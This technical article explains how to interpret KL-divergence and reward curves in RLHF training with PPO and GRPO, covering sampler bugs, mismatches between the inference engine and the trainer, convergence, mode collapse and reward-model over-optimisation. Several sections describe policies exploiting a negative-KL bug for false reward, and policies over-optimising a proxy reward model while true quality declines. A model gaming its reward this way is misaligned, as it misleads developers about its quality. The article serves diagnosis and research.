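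Padding on the left of a prompt can also shift the position numbers that the model uses to locate each token. Huang and colleagues document that OpenAI's original code masks out the padding and adjusts the positions to match. When the code does this properly, very little error remains. Switching the padding side changed the average score of the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only about 0.0005.

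In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) list two other ways the scored data can differ from the sampled data. If a program converts a response to text and then tokenizes it again, the new tokens may differ from the ones the policy generated. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer avoids this. If the program drops responses because of their reward, the rest of the batch is no longer a random sample, so neither its average log ratio nor the noise test above is reliable.

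Dropout can make the KL negative before training has changed the policy. Suppose dropout is off when the policy generates the first batch, but on when the program computes the policy's log-probabilities and off for the reference model's. The sampler is then identical to the reference model, so KL(q‖π_ref) is zero and the logged value is −KL(q‖π). If both models use dropout, the errors tend to cancel on average but add noise to each token's estimate. Dropout also moves PPO's probability ratios away from 1 on the first pass.

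### The generation engine and the trainer

Large training runs usually use two programs to run the same policy. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the responses, because it is fast, and a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round at different points. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with FSDP on a model of 32 billion parameters and found that some tokens had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. The version of vLLM they used did not directly return the probabilities after its sampling adjustments, so they wrote a patch to obtain them.

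Most studies of this mismatch use tasks with verifiable rewards, mainly mathematics, but RLHF uses the same kinds of programs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace it to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. They generated answers to competition problems at temperature 1.0 without top-p, to keep sampling settings from affecting the comparison, and scored the same answers in the trainer. The mismatch over whole responses grew with their length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

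The mismatch between training and inference also depends on the type of model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found differences close to zero in an ordinary dense model. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, a tiny rounding error can change which sub-networks process a token. Most tokens still agreed closely, but a few differed enormously, and an average over the batch can easily hide those few.

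Rounding errors alone should rarely turn the KL to the reference negative. If they are small and unrelated to what training has changed, they add about the same amount to KL(q‖π_ref) and KL(q‖π), so the difference between the two stays close to the true value. A more dangerous mistake for this curve is to take the policy's log-probabilities from the trainer and the reference model's from the engine. At the first step, the engine's version of the reference model is also the sampler q, so the logged KL starts at −KL(q‖π), as in the dropout example.

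The other mistake is to leave old weights in the engine. If the program never copies the updated policy to the engine, the engine keeps sampling from the reference model. The logged value is then −KL(π_ref‖π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference. Li and colleagues tested this kind of delay on number puzzles with verifiable rewards, keeping the engine's initial weights for all 40 training steps. A 600-million-parameter model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training. It solved 46.5% after training on fresh samples, but 0.2% after training on the old model's samples without a correction.

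Li and colleagues separate the two sources of mismatch with one additional calculation. The trainer scores the tokens with the weights that the engine had when it wrote them:

$$\log\pi-\log q=\underbrace{(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log\pi_{\text{old}}-\log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Here π_old is the policy with the engine's weights, computed in the trainer. In their runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, while the lag grew with the updates. A gap that keeps growing therefore suggests that the engine's weights are old, but the numerical discrepancy can grow too. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch increase before training collapsed, even when the engine and the trainer had the same weights.

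TRL's GRPO trainer corrects for the mismatch by default when vLLM generates the responses. It weights each update by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, and caps or discards extreme weights. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, capping stabilises training even when the engine runs at much lower precision than the trainer. Hugging Face's formula for the correction covers the policy gradient but not the KL to the reference, so the KL curve may still need its own correction.

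A normal-looking KL curve does not rule out a mismatch either. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares GRPO runs on mathematics with a control run in which the inference engine's probabilities matched the trainer's exactly. The control run kept a training reward of about 0.93. In a run with vLLM, where the trainer recomputed the log-probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, yet k1 and k3 stayed close to their control values over the first 700 steps. Both estimated the KL to the previous policy, so the KL to the reference policy could have behaved differently. The result still shows that positive and negative token values can cancel in a batch average while a run is failing.

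### How a negative KL becomes reward

PPO subtracts β times k1 from the reward at every token, so a token with a negative k1 adds to the reward. These gains are harmless when the policy samples its own tokens, because penalties on other tokens outweigh them on average. With a faulty sampler, the penalties may no longer outweigh the gains. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning to earn a high score from the reward model, and that the KL can become so negative that this score barely affects the total reward.

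If every response received the same bonus, the policy would learn nothing from it, because PPO's value model would come to predict the bonus and the advantages would cancel it out. The bonus affects training when it differs between responses. Suppose that the minimum length is 20 tokens, and that the end-token probabilities from the earlier example apply once the policy has answered the question. A response that answers in 5 tokens and adds 15 forced tokens receives a bonus of 1.65 points, while one that answers in 18 tokens and adds 2 receives 0.22. If the reward model gives both the same score, PPO makes the early tokens of the shorter answer more probable. The policy learns to answer quickly and fill the remaining space, which increases the number of positions where blocking the end token produces a bonus.

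The loop is not inevitable, because the bonus shrinks when PPO makes the forced tokens more probable and the end token therefore less probable. The loop's strength depends on the advantages. Li and colleagues show, for any sampler q that differs from the policy π, that one part of the average update depends only on the mean advantage at a position. This part moves the policy toward the sampler if the mean is positive and away from it if the mean is negative. Moving away raises KL(q‖π), so the next logged KL is lower and the false reward is larger unless KL(q‖π_ref) rises as much.

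If the curve for the penalised reward (`objective/rlhf_reward` in TRL's PPO log) is above the curve for the proxy reward (`objective/scores`), the KL value is negative and the KL term is adding reward.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user reported an extreme KL of −5529.82 while training a small model to answer questions. The reward model was a classifier that judges whether a paragraph answers a question. TRL displayed a warning that a negative KL could precede failed training and suggested checking the generation settings. The run then produced undefined numbers and could no longer generate text. The user did not give the KL coefficient, but at β = 0.05, a KL that low would add about 276 points to the reward.

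The same log had an average PPO probability ratio of about 2.4 × 10^15, so at least one token's ratio must have been that high or higher. Because a new probability cannot exceed 1, the stored probability of that token was below about 4 × 10^−16. A policy would practically never sample such a token, so probably either the stored value did not match the distribution the token was sampled from, or the calculation had already broken down. The user tried a different number format, an explicit end token, a minimum length and other changes, but none fixed the problem. Adding a minimum length could have made it worse, and a lower learning rate only delayed the failure. This is one person's account, and the thread does not establish the cause.

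### Why k3 can hide the fault

k3 has no negative values, so a k3 curve cannot give this warning. With the two-token sampler that always picks A, k1 is −0.470 on every token and k3 is +0.130. The true KL is 0.223, so the k3 curve looks like that of a healthy run in which the policy has moved a little less than it really has. With tokens from the wrong source, as PyTorch notes in its documentation, k3 stays non-negative but estimates the KL in neither direction.

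The error in k3 can also be large. In the minimum-length example the ratio is 9, so k3 is 5.80 per token, more than three times the true KL. Someone who saw this curve would probably conclude that the policy had drifted too far and raise β. If the reward uses k1, as is common in PPO even when the log shows k3, a higher β would increase the false bonus.

Logging k1 and k3 together can detect a faulty sampler even when k1 is positive. They differ by ratio − 1, which averages zero when the policy has sampled the tokens, so the two curves should agree apart from noise. They differ by 0.6 nats per token in the two-token example and by 8 in the minimum-length example. The test works best early in a run, before rare tokens with huge ratios make k3 unreliable.

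### An order of checks

Lambert considers silent mistakes, such as wrong masking and stale caches, the hardest bugs in this kind of training, harder than mathematical errors. The checks below start with those that take the least effort.

1. Find out which KL the log contains, which estimator it uses and whether it is a sum or a mean over tokens. Convert it to nats per response and compare it with the noise table. If chance cannot explain the value, stop updating the policy, since further steps would train on a false reward.

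2. Go back to the first batch, before any update, and score it with both models in the trainer. The weights are identical, so every log ratio should be zero, apart from rounding. If they are not, look for dropout, different number formats, wrong position numbers or the wrong reference checkpoint.

3. Sample a new batch from the current policy at temperature 1, without top-k, top-p or a minimum length. If the KL becomes positive, switch the old settings back on one at a time to find the one responsible.

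4. Print a short response token by token, with both log-probabilities and the mask beside each token. The padding should contribute nothing, the real end token should count, and the token numbers should be the ones that the engine sampled.

5. Confirm that the engine has the latest weights, then compare its log-probabilities with the trainer's. Look at the largest differences as well as the mean. The training library Swift has an option for this: according to Swift's *training inference mismatch*, `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true` logs the size of the gap without changing the training.

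6. Change the learning rate or β only after these checks. Restart from a checkpoint saved before the KL turned negative, because correcting the sampler does not undo what the policy has already learned from the false reward.

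## What the shape of the KL curve says about convergence

With a sound sampler and a known estimator, the KL to the reference starts at zero and then rises, levels off, falls or jumps. We can better judge which of these shapes is a sign of convergence if we know where the curve would end at the best possible policy. For the penalised reward, that policy has an exact formula.

### The policy that training should reach

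Take a single prompt. If the policy makes a response y slightly more probable, the penalised reward changes at the rate r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + 1). At the optimum this rate has to be the same for every response, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets the rate equal to a constant and solves for the log ratio, which comes out as r/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Taking the exponential of both sides gives

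$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Under the optimal policy π*, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^{r/β}. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B equally often, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Then e^{r/β} is 7.39 for A and 1 for B, so the optimal policy writes A with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.881.

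| Probability of A | KL (nats) | Penalised reward | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference model) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.217 |
| 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.659 | 0.058 |
| 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.704 | 0.013 |
| 0.881 (optimum) | 0.328 | 0.717 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.045 |

A run that settles at 0.08 or 0.64 nats has not converged, even if its curves are flat. The policy at 0.64 nats has the highest proxy reward in the table, but the last part of its reward gain is smaller than the KL penalty added to get it.

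The shortfall in the last column equals β × KL(π‖π*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states for the general case. This KL behaves like a squared distance near the optimum, so the shortfall there is very small. At a probability of 0.80, the policy has made 94% of the possible gain in penalised reward, but its KL to the reference is only 59% of the final value. The penalised reward can therefore look flat while the KL to the reference is still clearly rising, so it is worth waiting for both to level off.

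### Why nobody knows the optimum for a real model

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that estimating it takes many samples, which can require a lot of compute and give very noisy results. The exponential causes the noise. At β = 0.05, a response gets e^20, or about 485 million, times as much weight in the sum as one that scores a point lower. A few excellent responses that the reference model almost never writes can dominate Z(x), and an ordinary sample will miss them.

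In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared PPO with the optimal policy in a small experiment. A model with 124 million parameters wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Because they had the reward function, they could work out the optimal policy, use sampling to estimate the highest reward achievable at each KL, and plot their PPO runs against that estimate. This comparison is much harder with long responses and a small β.

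One can partly test for convergence without knowing Z(x). According to the formula, r − β × log ratio is the same for every response to a prompt once the policy is optimal. In the example, it is 0.717 for both A and B. When the policy writes A 70% of the time, it is 0.83 for A and 0.26 for B, so writing A more often would still improve the objective. For a real model, one can sample several responses to each prompt and compute this quantity from the proxy reward and the summed log ratio. A wide spread within prompts means the policy has not converged. A narrow spread is weaker evidence of convergence, because a policy that writes only one response to each prompt has no spread.

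### Steady growth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that in PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL to the reference grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and were trained on a broad range of instructions. A policy moving at a constant speed in one direction would produce this curve, because close to the reference model, moving twice as far gives four times the KL. If the updates went in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the KL would grow only linearly. The difference is easier to see in a plot of the square root of the KL, where steady movement in one direction gives a straight line.

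A rising KL does not mean that the policy is improving. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the reward. With a fixed KL coefficient β, the penalised reward rises only if each additional nat of KL brings more than β points of proxy reward.

Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the KL need not settle at any particular value. Any policy that always earns the highest reward is optimal, and such policies can lie at very different distances from the reference model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run without the penalty that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on verifiable rewards. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then wandered. Lambert calls this shape healthy, and the wandering does not mean that the run failed to converge.

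### A plateau under a penalty

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the KL still rose almost without interruption, but it levelled off at the higher penalty coefficients. This shape is expected from the formula for the optimum, since the penalty's pull grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, until it balances the reward's pull. In their runs, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

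The level of the plateau depends on β, and a strong penalty can make a converged run look as if it never started training. In the two-response example with β = 5, the optimal policy produces A only 55% of the time and has a KL of 0.005 nats. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that coefficients above 0.12 impeded convergence in their PPO runs. They use "convergence failure" for runs in which the reward does not increase. Some of those runs may have been close to an optimum of the penalised reward that lay near the reference model.

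### A fall after a peak

In the same study, Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and batches of 64 responses. The KL usually fell in the second half of training. They attribute the fall to the KL term pulling the policy back toward the initial model once the policy has optimised the reward.

This is possible because, at a coefficient of 0.04, a 5-nat fall in the KL raises the penalised reward by 0.2 points if the proxy reward stays constant. Early updates are noisy and probably change many things that don't affect the reward, so the policy can later undo those changes without lowering it. Singhal and colleagues also chose the length of their runs, usually 150 to 200 steps, partly to give the KL time to fall. Extending runs to as many as 400 steps generally improved neither the reward nor the win rate with simulated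 judges, which is consistent with the policy having converged. Setting the coefficient to zero when the KL peaks would test their explanation directly, because the KL should then stop falling if they are right.

A fall in KL is a good sign only if the proxy reward does not fall too. If both fall, the policy is losing what it learned. KL summed over tokens can also fall because responses have become shorter, and logged KL can fall because of the sampling faults described earlier.

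### A sudden jump

If a single bad update caused the jump, the KL to the previous policy will have jumped one step earlier. According to Lambert, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

If the KL to the previous policy stayed normal, the cause may lie in the reference model. A reference model whose distribution is too narrow gives some tokens almost no probability. If it gives a token a probability of 10^−10 and the policy starts to produce that token, each occurrence can add as much as 23 nats to the KL. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines an extreme case outside language modelling, in which the reference policy's average actions were held fixed while its distribution around them was gradually narrowed. The KL and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable.

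Replacing the reference model also makes the KL curve jump. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If the current policy becomes the new reference, the KL drops to zero even though the policy has not changed.

### Plateaus that are not convergence

A learning rate that decays to zero can flatten the KL curve even when the policy is still far from the optimum. Suppose the policy moves in the same direction throughout the run, with steps proportional to the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the last tenth of the run contributes 19% of the final KL. With a linear decay to zero, it contributes 2%. Such a plateau can be tested by restarting from the last checkpoint with the learning rate from the middle of the run. If the KL and the penalised reward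 both start to rise again, the learning rate schedule caused the plateau.

Some newer methods limit the size of updates more directly. *LoGRA* (2026) compares several budgets for the predicted KL of each update, including one that shrinks from 2 × 10^−4 to 2 × 10^−5 over 1,500 steps. This budget slows the policy down by design, so the KL curve would flatten whether or not the policy had converged. Between steps 700 and 800, runs with the shrinking budget solved 71.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 71.0% for a small constant budget and 70.3% without any KL control. With two seeds per setting, these differences are too small to show that shrinking the budget helps.

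**Clipping.** The PPO loss, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it for language models, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

where ρ_t is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, A_t is its advantage, and ε is commonly 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has a ρ_t above 1.2, its gradient is exactly zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage below 0.8. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes this as a hard step: a token contributes either its full advantage or nothing.

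Clipping slows the policy but can't stop it for long, because the limit resets with every batch. A token whose probability grows by 20% per batch needs 35 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.5. Over a short stretch of the log, growth this slow can look like a plateau. The clip fraction will be high in this case, but it should be low near an optimum.

Each term of the loss contains the advantage, so a batch in which all advantages are zero does not change the policy. This happens at the optimum, where every response has the same penalised reward, but it can also happen at a very poor policy. Suppose the policy in the two-response example now writes B every time. Its KL is 0.693 nats and its penalised reward is −0.347, far below the optimum of 0.717. Once PPO's value model predicts −0.347, the advantages are zero and the curves go flat. The policy stays there because it never writes A, so no batch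 includes A's higher reward.

In GRPO, advantages vanish when all responses to a prompt get the same score. This is common with verifiable rewards, where the responses in a group may all be right or all be wrong. A reward model rarely gives different responses exactly the same score, but the policy may write the same response several times. If the GRPO loss includes a KL penalty, the penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model after the advantages vanish. The KL can then fall for much the same reason as in the explanation by Singhal and colleagues, even if the policy has not found a high reward.

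### When a controller sets the KL

A KL curve can also be flat because the program adjusts β to keep it flat. Ziegler and colleagues introduced this for language models because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL, written T here, and updated β after each batch:

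$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\Big(1+0.1\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\tfrac{\mathrm{KL}}{T}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\big)\Big)$$

KL/T − 1 is the relative error, and the clip function keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2.

One sentiment experiment had a KL target of 8 nats. At 8.4 nats, the relative error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 10 nats, the error is 0.25, which the formula clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest increase possible in one update, and at that rate β takes about 35 updates to double. When KL is below the target, β falls and the policy can move further from the reference model.

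A flat KL curve in such a run shows that the controller works. The curve would be flat at 8 nats whether the policy had found the best responses available at that distance or was still improving. The penalised reward is also hard to interpret, because its definition changes with β. If β doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 at a KL of 8 nats, the penalised reward falls by 0.8 points even if the policy stays the same.

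The β and proxy reward curves are more useful. If β keeps rising while the KL stays at the target, it takes a growing penalty to hold the policy there, and training has not settled. If β and the proxy reward have both levelled off, the policy may be near the optimum for that KL, though this could still be one of the other false plateaus.

Controllers have become less common but have not disappeared. Lambert writes that current practice favours a small constant β, or no KL penalty in many recipes for reasoning, and that TRL has deleted its controller. PyTorch's TorchRL library still documents the rule of Ziegler and colleagues, as *AdaptiveKLController*. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, keeps the KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token with a controller that responds to past errors and the error's rate of change as well as the current error. Anyone reading an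 unfamiliar log should therefore check whether β was constant before interpreting a plateau.

### The rule that KL should stay between 0 and 10

Hugging Face advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10 so that the policy's text stays close to the reference model's. The lower limit is sound because a clearly negative value indicates a fault, but the upper limit depends on the setup.

Response length matters most when applying the 10-nat rule. The generation settings that Hugging Face recommends on the same page allow at most 32 new tokens, and 10 nats over 32 tokens is 0.31 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats over 24 tokens is similar, at 0.33 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the rule would allow only 0.01 nats per token. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 4.8 nats over 32 tokens, which is within the limit, but to 150 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is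 15 times the limit.

The upper limit is useless if the log reports mean KL per token, because a policy could be writing nonsense long before it reached 10 nats per token. At that mean, the policy would typically give its tokens 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does.

The KL at the optimum also depends on β and on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. If the scores for each prompt were normally distributed with that variance, the optimal policy would have a KL of 1/(2β²), which is 8 nats at β = 0.25, 50 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.05. The last figure is unrealistic because it assumes responses that score 20 standard deviations above average. But a run with a small β may still have to go well beyond 10 nats to converge. Stopping it at 10 is a form of early stopping,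 which may be a good decision if the reward model is unreliable farther from the reference model.

The same KL can also correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. Within a single method and setup, however, the gold reward peaked at consistent KL values. A team can therefore find an upper limit for KL by evaluating checkpoints from an earlier run and noting the KL at which quality began to decline.

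### Why even the true optimum can be narrow

A policy can converge exactly as intended and still give almost the same answer every time. GX-Chen and colleagues show why in a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 (first released as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). They compare the probabilities of two responses under the optimal policy. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

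$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to generate either of two responses, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimal policy generates the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as often as the other. At β = 0.05, it does so 7.4 times as often. The optimal policy magnifies this small reward difference even though it may be only an error in the reward model's scores.

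If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is usual with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays as rare relative to the common one as it was in the reference model.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely under the trained policy. In one simulation, a response with a reward of 0.75 had a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and one with a reward of 1.0 had −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

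Researchers disagree about how to describe the cause of mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the reverse KL, which it says drives a policy toward a single peak of the target distribution, and recommends approximating the forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues had disputed this common view in 2025, arguing that it holds when fitting a simple distribution, such as one Gaussian, to a target with several peaks. A flexible model can match several peaks under either KL, provided that the target has them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This agrees with the formula, in which the reward term grows without limit as β approaches zero.

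*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too, and infers that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the inference is too strong for practical purposes, because a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never be sampled.

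The KL value does not show this narrowness. If the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the reference model gives that answer once in a thousand samples, the KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is within the range from 0 to 10.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target instead of the penalty. Among the responses in a batch with rewards above a threshold, their method chooses the one that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor. Each of the other responses above the threshold then receives the anchor's reward plus β times the anchor's log-probability minus its own, both measured under the reference model. Substituting these rewards into the formula shows that all the responses above the threshold are equally probable at the optimum. They report that the method improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

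## What a rising reward curve shows and what it misses

Training moves the policy toward an optimum that depends on the reward model's scores, and some of those scores are wrong. A policy near that optimum may therefore write worse responses than it did a thousand steps earlier. The proxy reward curve will not show the decline, because it is a plot of the same scores.

A rising proxy reward shows that the optimiser works, provided the rise is larger than the noise. The policy is giving more probability to responses that the reward model scores highly, which would be unlikely if the advantages had the wrong sign or the program matched scores to the wrong responses. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the mean of 512 responses has a standard error of 0.08, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 0.12, so a rise of 0.1 could be chance but a rise of 0.5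 is real.

The size of a rise in reward also translates into a predicted preference rate. Under the reward model's training loss, if one response scores one point above another for the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 73%. For a two-point gap, it is 88%. However, nobody has checked these predictions against raters' choices on the new kinds of text that the policy learns to write.

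### Why the level has no absolute meaning

A reward of 2.5 has no meaning by itself, because the zero of the scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any prompt-dependent constant C(x) to the scores leaves the reward model's training loss unchanged. The scores can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but not necessarily responses to different prompts.

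The average reward can change because the prompts change, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose responses to cooking questions average 3 points and responses to mathematics questions average −1. If the share of cooking questions in a batch rises from 40% to 60%, the mean reward rises from 0.6 to 1.4. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average reward before updating the policy, so the shift doesn't harm the update, but it still appears in the reward curve.

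Reward models trained in the same way can also have different zero points. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds. The four models agreed with human raters almost equally often, yet their mean scores on the same validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. Scores from a single model typically varied by only 1.4 points. Scores from a single 6.9-billion-parameter model varied more, by 1.9 points, so a one-point gain was a smaller improvement on its scale. Some programs also standardise rewards. If the log records rewards after the program has shifted each batch to a mean of zero, the curve stays at zero however much the policy changes.

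It helps to score the reference model's responses and some human-written ones with the same reward model. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the supervised model's summary scored −3.4, the human-written one −1.7 and the PPO policy's 2.9. The policy's summary scored about 4.5 points higher than the human-written one, which corresponds to a predicted 99% chance that a rater would choose it. Checking that prediction requires human ratings.

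### The experiment that measured over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Collecting human judgements at many points along many runs would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model. This 6-billion-parameter model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred.

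Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimisation.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the highest-scoring under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold score is this erratic on single prompts, and its smooth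 rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with a formula for each method. Both use the square root of the KL to the initial policy, d = √KL, which behaves roughly like a distance. They call the coefficients α and β. With a and b instead, since β already stands for the KL penalty coefficient, the laws are

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

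R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, and each method has its own a and b. The first term gives the initial rise and the second the eventual fall. At the peak the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, this means a − b log d − b = 0, so

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

For best-of-n, the condition is a − 2bd = 0, which gives d* = a/2b and a gain of a²/4b.

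For a PPO run with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when d* = e^1.5, or 4.48, which is a KL of 20 nats. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, but it grew roughly in proportion to d at higher KL, so the table uses an assumed proxy gain of 0.5d.

| KL (nats) | d | Proxy gain (assumed) | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
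| 20 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 7.1 | −0.42 |

The proxy reward has the same slope against d before and after the peak at 20 nats, so someone who watches only that curve has no reason to stop. The peak is broad, so the stopping point need not be exact. At 10 or 40 nats, the policy would still have more than 90% of the maximum gain.

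With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, best-of-n would peak at d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 responses per prompt.

The reinforcement learning law also implies that the gain falls back to zero at d = e^{a/b}, which is e times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the coefficients are. In runs without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If such a run reached its best policy at step 500, it would lose all of its gain by about step 1,360.

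The peak is very sensitive to b. In the PPO runs, a single value of a worked for all proxy sizes, while b fell as the proxies grew. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A KL limit that worked with one reward model can therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. Policy size affected the peak's position much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

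Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure, because they chose it over several alternatives for how well it extrapolated, and because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

### What the KL penalty changed

The KL penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as early stopping. But at any given KL, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without it. This widened the gap between the two rewards, and a plot of proxy reward against KL would have made the penalised runs look better.

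Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. Their measurements do not support the claim in Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. However, the measurements come from a single setup with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

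### Why the gold reward turns down

Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall on their own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses with a high proxy score, part of the excess is quality and part is luck, and the expected share of quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

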